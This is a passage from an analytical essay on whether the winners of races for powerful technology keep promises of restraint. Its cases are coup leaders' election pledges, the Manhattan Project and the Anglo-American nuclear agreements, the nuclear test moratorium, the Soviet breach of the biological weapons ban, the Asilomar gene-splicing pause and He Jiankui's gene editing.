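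The two-thirds who didn't try to stay show that powerful people often do leave on time. It helped that others had written the limit into law, that rival politicians were ready to take over, and that former presidents can usually expect a pension rather than prison. Some of those who left may have wanted to stay but judged that they would fail. Those who tried to stay, like the juntas, preferred changing the rules to defying them, so a sudden proposal to rewrite the rules is a useful warning sign.

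Election pledges are easier still to keep, because a party doesn't usually lose office by keeping them. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges. But a party can break a pledge because it lacks the votes or the money, whereas a junta is rarely unable to give up power. A broken promise to hold elections is therefore better evidence of what the promiser wanted than a broken promise to build a railway.

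### How far the comparison with a race holds

Coup leaders promise to give up power when they are weak and have to keep the promise after they have had time to grow stronger. The winner of a race for a technology would often be in the same position. Like Traoré, the winner might also decide whether conditions were safe enough to give up control.

Even successful coup leaders are usually much weaker than the holder of a decisive advantage would be. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, fewer than half of them survive two years in power, and fewer than a quarter reach six. Many who held elections had good reason to think they would otherwise lose everything. In Goemans and Marinov's model, a ruler gives up power only if he values an election more than his chance of keeping power without one. A ruler almost certain to keep power would rarely hold an election unless he was nearly as happy with the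 voters' choice as with his own rule. The record from 1991 to 2004 is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to whether a dominant winner would give up power.

The record of coup leaders may be too pessimistic a guide to how people racing to control a technology would behave. Coup leaders have already shown that they will break the law and risk killing people to get power, and most scientists and company directors have done neither. Officers with more scruples don't attempt coups, so they don't appear in the data. A racer who competes lawfully may be more likely to keep a promise than the average coup leader, although a race can also select for ruthlessness.

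Pressure for elections deterred some of the plotters who would have broken their promises, and weak states attracted others, but nobody knows how large either group was, so these biases can't be subtracted from one another. Neither the 56 percent from one period nor the zero out of seven from the other should be taken as the probability that the winner of a technological race would keep its word. The difference between the two is more informative, because military rulers in poor countries made much the same promise in both periods, and far more of them left when somebody they needed insisted that they leave.

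A junta's promise is also unusually easy to check, because people can see whether an election has taken place by the promised date. If a company promised to give humanity control of a powerful technology, there would be no agreed procedure for the transfer and perhaps no obvious recipient. The company could do as Gabon's junta did and hand control to a new body run by its own founder. Or it could hand over control in good faith but still employ the people who know how to rebuild the technology, much as Ne Win still had his army after he gave up power in 1960.

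## The atomic bomb and promises made during the war

In July 1945 the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and for the next four years no other country had one. No other race for a technology has given such a clear winner such a powerful prize. The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the bomb, also left extensive records, so outsiders can compare what officials promised during the race with what they did afterwards.

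### The race that Germany wasn't running

In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb. They worried that German scientists were already building one, and the only defense they could think of was threatening to retaliate with a similar weapon. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that they wanted production to start even if nobody intended to use the bomb to attack.

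American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that June that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German program. He assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, which was prudent but also convenient, since he wanted the American program to move faster. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort, and afterward ran only a modest research program.

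The Allies learned gradually that Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while definite doubts remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was speaking of the race in the past tense to members of Congress. In November, the scientific head of Alsos, an Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

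The reason for hurrying therefore faded over more than a year, and no one had to decide on any particular day whether to carry on without it. Groves's standard of proof made stopping even harder, because a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a tiny chance of one could justify almost anything.

### Why almost everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left on Christmas Eve 1944. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit because Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he later told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein that he left because of the Alsos findings. Bernstein wrote about their exchanges in The New York Review of Books.

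Rotblat also tried to explain why his colleagues didn't leave the project. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the bomb had ended the war with Japan before working to ensure that nobody used it again. Some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide.

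The first two groups were postponing restraint, much as racers do when they promise to be careful once they are ahead. The test that some of them were waiting for took place on 16 July 1945, and the Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Rotblat was writing forty years afterwards about people who had stayed when he left, so his account may be unfair to some of them. A physicist who believed the bomb would save many lives in the Pacific had a serious reason to stay.

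Rotblat's departure couldn't influence anyone, because security officers forbade him to explain why he left. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Many of these scientists had assumed that they were building a deterrent against Hitler, but there is no sign that Roosevelt or Groves ever promised to use the bomb only for that purpose, so it would be wrong to say that the government broke a promise to them. In 1943 Vannevar Bush, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, was already discussing with him how the program's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind.

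### Two warnings that didn't reach the president

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists in Chicago argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the way the United States first used the bomb would affect whether anyone trusted the country later. They predicted that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted to abolish the weapon. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, so that the United States could say it had the weapon but had not used it.

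The Franck Report also appealed to American self-interest. It argued that even if a nuclear arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start, because other countries would work harder once they knew the bomb worked. The report suggested that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

When James Franck went to Washington to deliver the report, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read any of the report. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already recommended using it on Japan without warning.

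Four senior scientists (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos) also rejected a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they said they could propose none likely to end the war. But they too worried about trust between countries, and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and asking how they could all cooperate. President Harry Truman later told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

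Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American program by drafting a letter for Albert Einstein to sign in 1939, made another appeal the day after the test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues wrote that America's lead in atomic power "brings with it the obligation of restraint". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

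Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that Groves kept it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves also had the results of a poll of the Chicago scientists. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* reports that only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, while 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender.

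The petition might not have changed much even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, and Japan's government didn't accept them. Truman could have said that this met Szilard's conditions, though the terms left out the emperor's future, which mattered greatly to Japan's leaders. The scientists had also lost most of their bargaining power, because the army had needed them to build a bomb in 1942 but already had one by the time they petitioned.

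### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

Britain was ahead in 1941. Its scientists had a detailed plan for a bomb, and Roosevelt suggested a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the world. He said that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was averse to "putting myself completely at his mercy". A year later, Britain couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to share.

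Churchill got Britain back into the project through an agreement he and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent. It promised full exchange of scientific research, but for the design and operation of large plants it required only exchange that would help finish the bomb quickly. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

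The two leaders went much further at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. They agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. They also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control, an idea the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged on them.

Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed this memorandum to anyone in his government. This may be slightly overstated, because according to a handwritten note on the British copy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, received another copy to pass to Cherwell. But when Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials responsible had no authenticated text. Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph, which Churchill enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

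In November 1945, Truman signed a promise of his own. With Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, and Mackenzie King of Canada, he declared a desire for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The following spring, Attlee asked for help building reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that he had never understood the phrase to cover building plants and that it meant only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on sharing information, which would benefit Britain.

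Congress then ended the argument. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the atomic program from the army to a civilian commission. It also made passing on "restricted data", civilian as well as military, a crime punishable by death, with no exception for Britain. On the scale used for other racers' promises, the allies' record looks like this:

| Promise | What happened | Verdict |
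|---|---|---|
| Quebec: seek consent before using the bomb | Britain consented in July 1945, and the two governments dropped the clause in 1948 | Kept, then openly revised |
| Quebec: share what was needed to finish the bomb | British scientists worked on it until the war ended, though Groves restricted what they learned | Kept, because the wording was loose |
| Hyde Park: continue full collaboration after the war | American officials withheld plant designs, and then the law forbade sharing them | Broken |
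| Washington, 1945: "full and effective cooperation" | The countries shared ore and some science | Kept in part |

Truman was right that the Quebec Agreement didn't oblige him to help Britain build plants in peacetime. The Hyde Park text is much harder to explain away, because it covered military and commercial work after the war and neither side could end it alone.

### Would Congress have kept the promise if it had known?

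Members of Congress passed the McMahon Act without having seen the wartime agreements, which they learned about only in 1947. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes Senator Brien McMahon telling Churchill in 1952 that if they had seen the agreement, "there would have been no McMahon Act". On this view, the breach was an unintended result of secrecy, because new decision-makers can't honor a promise they don't know about.

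The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Truman refused Attlee's request in April 1946, before either house had passed the bill. Stimson had asked for the Hyde Park text the previous summer, so at least the executive branch knew it existed. Hillsdale College's *Atomic Special Relationship* describes Congress and Truman as "either ignorant or dismissive" of the agreements, and by spring 1946 "dismissive" seems the better word for Truman.

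The bill had originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But in February 1946 the public learned about a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had included a British physicist. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section soon became "Control of Information". If senators in that mood had known of the agreements with Britain, they might have made an exception for it, but they might also have repudiated the agreements.

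The senators' reaction when they finally learned of the agreement suggests the second. Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were very disturbed by the clause requiring British consent before the United States used the bomb, and they pressed for its removal, according to a 1950 State Department record. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* notes that they raised it with Forrestal during discussions of Marshall Plan aid to Europe. McMahon may have been sincere about what he himself would have done. But he was speaking six years later to the man who had signed the agreement, and his colleagues had responded to the news by asking for fewer obligations to Britain.

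Secrecy probably made the breach easier and more complete without being its main cause. It also gave American diplomats an answer to British complaints. In June 1947, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told them of a feeling in Britain that the United States hadn't observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. The reply, in a State Department telegram, was that American law prohibited a full exchange. This was true, and it excused the diplomats, but their own government had passed the law.

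Officials in Washington reopened talks at the end of 1947. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that one aim of the talks had been to end secret wartime agreements that placed "unwarranted restraints" on the United States. The British delegates arrived with instructions not to give up any of their uranium stockpile of about 3,200 tons. They agreed to reduce it to a small fraction of that and to let the United States have all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, they got an exchange of information in a few areas, from which Lovett expected the United States to learn more than it gave.

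### How cooperation came back

Britain had already decided to build its own bomb. At a secret meeting in January 1947, Bevin said that the country couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and two years later decided to build a hydrogen bomb too.

Appeals to the wartime promises achieved little in the meantime. Churchill, back in office, went to Washington in January 1952 expecting to shame the Truman administration into sharing, and came home with nothing tangible. Dwight Eisenhower was more sympathetic and thought the 1946 law treated allies unreasonably, but this brought Britain few practical benefits at first, partly because his adviser on atomic energy disagreed with him.

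In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that Britain and the United States pool their efforts. By then Britain had bombers, atomic weapons and the beginnings of a hydrogen bomb to contribute. The two countries signed a Mutual Defense Agreement in 1958, 12 years after the McMahon Act. The nuclear powers began a moratorium on tests the same year.

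The timing suggests that the United States resumed sharing because it needed a capable ally more than it had in 1946, not because officials felt bound by what Roosevelt had signed. Personal trust between Eisenhower and Macmillan, who had known each other during the war, made the deal easier. But similar trust between Churchill and Roosevelt had produced the Hyde Park memorandum, which lost its value when Roosevelt died.

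### The offer to give up the bomb

Truman, Attlee and King declared in November 1945 that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic power, and called for a United Nations commission to control it. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the plan an American committee wrote the following spring. The committee started from the premise that the United States was already committed to seeking international control "by all reasonable means".

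The committee didn't think inspectors could police national atomic programs, because a country making fuel for power stations does much the same work as one making bombs. It proposed that an international authority mine the uranium and run the dangerous plants, and that countries do only safer work, under license. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant wouldn't have to work out what it was for, because no country would be allowed to have one. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would have time to react before it could build many bombs.

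Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He added punishments for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted on the Council, so the veto was its main protection.

Each side wanted the other to act first. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would take control of mines and plants in stages, and the United States would scrap its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union countered with a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring their destruction within three months of ratification, according to an American government chronology hosted by ICAAD. It also insisted on keeping its veto over whatever control system followed.

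Each government had reason to reject the order of steps the other proposed. If the Soviet Union had gone first, it would have stopped its own program and shown foreigners where its uranium and factories were while the United States could still bomb them. If the United States had gone first, it would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, with no reliable way to learn whether Soviet scientists were still at work. The United States could have reversed its step more easily, because its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't have made the locations of its factories secret again.

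Truman had also left himself little room to bargain. Before Baruch's appointment, Vandenberg had gone angrily to the White House over reports that the United States might share information before safeguards were ready. According to Time's *International Safety in a Package*, Truman promised him that no atomic secrets would be released until a full security system was in effect. That promise made the offer to Moscow less attractive.

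The United Nations commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The American offer was conditional and its condition was never met, so it counts as not yet tested, and nobody can know whether Truman would have scrapped the last bomb.

Baruch's attack on the veto probably mattered less than people who regret the failure often claim. Stalin had ordered a crash program after Hiroshima, and the original version of the plan would also have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines. The Franck committee's warning may also have been right, since the use of the bomb on two cities can hardly have reassured Moscow, but Stalin had many other reasons for distrust.

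### Why there was no preventive war

In 1945 the United States was in the position of Fearon's declining state, with a large advantage that it expected to lose. Some American officers and commentators argued for war before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that such thinking was more common than people later remembered. But Truman never started such a war. In October 1945 he had called the new weapon a "sacred trust". That phrase was too vague to count as a specific promise, though an unprovoked atomic attack would surely have violated it.

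One explanation is that the monopoly was much less useful than it sounds. By the government's later count, the United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Each early bomb could destroy a few square miles, few aircraft could carry them, and the Soviet army might have responded by occupying much of western Europe. By Powell's reasoning, a war that destructive might not have been worth starting.

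Others emphasize moral aversion. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces the growth of a taboo against using nuclear weapons to these years. In 1948, Truman told his atomic energy chief that the bomb wasn't a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. He had ordered its use three years earlier, so this aversion must have grown afterward or applied mainly to starting a war.

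Intelligence errors may also have helped keep the peace. Houghton writes in a study of the period that the Soviet test of August 1949 shocked American intelligence because most analysts had expected it several years later. Leaders who expect a rival to get the bomb in 1953 have less reason to attack in 1949. The public was also tired of war, and the government had sent most of its soldiers home.

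The small stockpile can't be the whole explanation. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 5, and Truman still publicly rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy review, had argued against it that April on both practical and moral grounds. It said that bombing alone probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Because both reasons weighed against attacking, we can't tell from the record what Truman would have done if an attack had been easy and certain to succeed.

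This is still evidence of restraint. A more ruthless government might have gambled, or at least issued ultimatums. But the monopoly fell well short of a decisive advantage, and the United States did not give it up. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, it sent bombers to Britain of a type that could be adapted to carry atomic weapons, and left Moscow to infer what that meant.

### A promise to disarm, with no date

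The nuclear powers made another promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and in return could get help with civilian nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

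Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits governments to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline for disarming. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also conclude the negotiations, but no court can force them to do so.

Judging by warhead numbers, the nuclear powers seem to have kept their promise in part. They had roughly 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. By the start of 2025 the total had fallen to about 12,300, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated large cuts as the Cold War ended, and most of the progress came between 1987 and the early 2000s. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, China is building more, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026.

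The countries that gave up the option of building a bomb could once press the nuclear powers for more by threatening to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. Their negotiators had limited the treaty to 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in exchange for further pledges from the nuclear powers, and so gave up their one scheduled chance to make that threat.

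## Research moratoria and weapons bans

The United States already had the atomic bomb when it offered to give it up. Other competitors have promised restraint while their rivals could still catch up or retaliate. Such promises ought to be easier to keep than a winner's, because rivals can punish violations more severely before anyone has won. But the Soviet Union broke two of them, one openly and one secretly.

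### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. It had just finished an unusually intense series, and it reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with its own tests. Eisenhower (1958) complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise came in "bold headlines" and the exception in "small type".

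Before agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons, the Americans and British wanted to know whether they could detect violations. According to the National Security Archive, they arranged with Khrushchev for experts from both sides to study the question. The experts concluded that supervision was technically possible. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for one year from the start of talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". American and British tests ceased when the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension anyway. After that, none of the three countries tested a weapon for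 almost three years.

The promises grew weaker during those years. In 1959 Eisenhower overruled his defense officials and extended the American pause in testing by two months, while the Soviet Union said it wouldn't resume until another country did, as Time reported. Eisenhower let the American promise expire that December. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the country "free to resume" and promised only to announce any tests beforehand. The United States then went 20 months without testing, without a promise to do so.

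Other countries could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but they struggled to tell a small underground one from an earthquake. They could not detect still smaller experiments, and the Americans carried some out. In 1959, designers at the Los Alamos laboratory realized that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in some bombs already in service. To find out, they needed to fire conventional explosives around a reduced amount of uranium or plutonium. Nobody had discussed such experiments when the moratorium began. Eisenhower approved them in secret, on the understanding that each was "not a nuclear weapon test". Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, count 35 at Los Alamos, the largest releasing as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

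Thorn and Westervelt say that nobody could call these experiments nuclear explosions, and the safety concern behind them was real. When a B-52 later crashed in Spain, the conventional explosive in one of its bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Designers had modified that type of bomb because of the experiments. But the United States had decided alone and in secret which experiments its promise allowed.

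Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 that he was ending the nuclear test moratorium. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov.space records Khrushchev's reply that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and tested a bomb on 1 September. On 5 September President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, according to the chronology hosted by ICAAD.

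In *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet commanders wanted to resume testing for technical reasons, above all to develop defenses against missiles, and that the Berlin crisis had settled the timing. They also thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. That expectation was reasonable, since the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for tests, although Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) shows Khrushchev telling India's prime minister that week that the tests were part of an answer to American mobilization, and admitting that they had made Kennedy's position harder.

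The Soviet Union is more fairly described as having broken its promise not to test than as having openly revised it. It gave two days' notice, but the promise applied every day, and Soviet crews had been preparing test sites for many months while it was in force. The Soviet Union had a partial excuse, since France, an American ally, had started testing in 1960. But France had never joined the moratorium, and the Americans and British had not resumed testing.

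Easy detection did not deter Khrushchev from breaking this promise, because he wanted everyone to notice. The tests were meant to frighten the West over Berlin, and in October they included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The breach also led to stricter demands for the next agreement. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that by early 1962 Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as monitors to detect tests. The treaty that the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect.

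### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He said the United States would give up lethal and incapacitating weapons alike because their consequences were "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". The country was also giving up fairly little, since it had thousands of nuclear weapons. His secret order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined the program to defense but allowed any offensive research needed for defense. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Central Intelligence Agency disobeyed and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975.

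The Biological Weapons Convention, which Britain had proposed, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Under its first article, as summarized in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They may still grow dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so the same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The convention has no inspectors. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research.

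Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, a new organization that posed as civilian. According to Leitenberg, the program grew to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of its plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was one of Biopreparat's leaders, calls the program the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world.

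The Soviet government's decision to develop biological weapons despite signing a ban is still secret, so historians rely on interviews with scientists who were not present when it was made. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the program's most influential advocate.

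Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work, and when the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had made this distrust worse by feeding the Soviet Union false information about their weapons research. Until mid-1971, a double agent was passing on messages that a secret offensive program continued.

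Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that this deception did not cause the decision to violate the convention. But he and Zilinskas say in their joint history that a false belief in American cheating may have led to the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax program, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might cheat more if it thought its rival was cheating too. Nixon had kept his word on nearly everything but failed to convince the Soviet government that he had.

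Outsiders took a long time to prove the Soviet violation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but denied it to them directly. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it. But Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin left the same military officials in charge, and that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

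### The gene-splicing pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading.

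The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They were also giving something up, because they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, and several groups were already planning experiments with it. Other biologists resented precautions. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at a 1973 meeting that people who believed in curing cancer should accept some risk. Many scientists also protested against the 1974 letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed".

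About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the recombinant DNA work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The hazards were still largely unmeasured, but the signatories kept their promise, because the letter calling for the pause had allowed it to end once there were ways to prevent the recombinant DNA from spreading.

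"Universally" probably means "by every laboratory that published its work". One aim of the Soviet weapons program was to use the new genetics to make germs that resist antibiotics, work very close to the first type of experiment on the list. Soviet genetics lagged well behind, and there is no sign that a military laboratory managed such an experiment during those seven months, though nobody at Asilomar could have ruled it out.

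### He Jiankui and a rule he never signed

By 2015, scientists could edit genes cheaply and fairly precisely with CRISPR. That December, the American, British and Chinese academies hosted a summit in Washington. Its organizing committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to people until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Under the statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology), researchers could edit embryos in the laboratory, but the edited embryos "should not be used to establish a pregnancy".

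In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). The organizers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, called the procedure irresponsible. Their list of its flaws, quoted in the biotechnology magazine GEN, began with an inadequate medical reason and a poorly designed protocol. Campaigners wrote in the *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that the 2015 statement was supposed to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves.

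He Jiankui had not signed the 2015 statement, so strictly he broke no commitment of his own. Berg and his colleagues had said what they themselves would not do and invited others to join them. The 2015 committee told a worldwide profession what would be irresponsible. It did not list people who had agreed or set a date for deciding whether its conditions were met.

A pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo looks like any other, and several American scientists who had heard about the one in He Jiankui's trial raised no public alarm. It became public because a journalist came across the trial's registration papers and because He Jiankui wanted the credit. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

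### Four cases side by side

| Case | Rivalry | Gain from cheating | Ease of detection | End date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Very strong | Large | Easy, except for small underground tests | None for the Soviet promise; December 1959 for the American one | Soviet Union: broken. United States: kept |
| Biological weapons ban | Very strong | Large in Soviet eyes, small in American ones | Very hard | None | Soviet Union: broken. United States: kept, apart from the toxin |
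| Gene-splicing pause | Moderate | Small | Easy once results were published | Review at a meeting in early 1975 | Kept |
| Gene-editing statement | Moderate | Fame for whoever was first | Hard until somebody talked | None | Broken, if it bound the whole profession |

These cases can't show that promises hold when the rivalry is mild, the gain from cheating is small and the end is in sight, though that may well be right. The gene-splicing pause had all three advantages, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The entries for gain also come from people who know how each case ended, and it is easy to call a temptation large after somebody has given in to it. Because these are all famous cases, the list would also miss a pause that worked without fuss or a breach that nobody discovered.

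However, a few cases are enough to refute a general rule. Khrushchev's tests show that easy detection doesn't guarantee restraint. Legal force doesn't guarantee it either. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only one of the four that was binding under international law, and the Soviet Union violated it for at least 17 years.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same convention, and each had about as much trouble seeing into the other's laboratories. The United States largely complied, while the Soviet Union built an industrial-scale biological weapons program. The convention's wording and lack of inspectors can't explain that difference by themselves. The Americans placed less value on the weapons, and their press and Congress could embarrass an agency that kept some. The Soviet program had powerful patrons, and almost no one was free to ask about it.

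### Was Asilomar a model?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that researchers can restrain themselves. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory rules, presents it as a precedent for self-governance and says that by acting first, "scientists avoided restrictive legislation". *Trust in Science* describes how some of the people who had called for the 1974 pause joined the debate over CRISPR and invoked the earlier one. It also quotes Berg's recollection that researchers had feared "crippling restrictions" if the matter went to public debate. They may also have been sincerely worried about cancer. But a pause that protects scientists from legislation is partly in their own interest, so it is weaker evidence that they will give up something they badly want.

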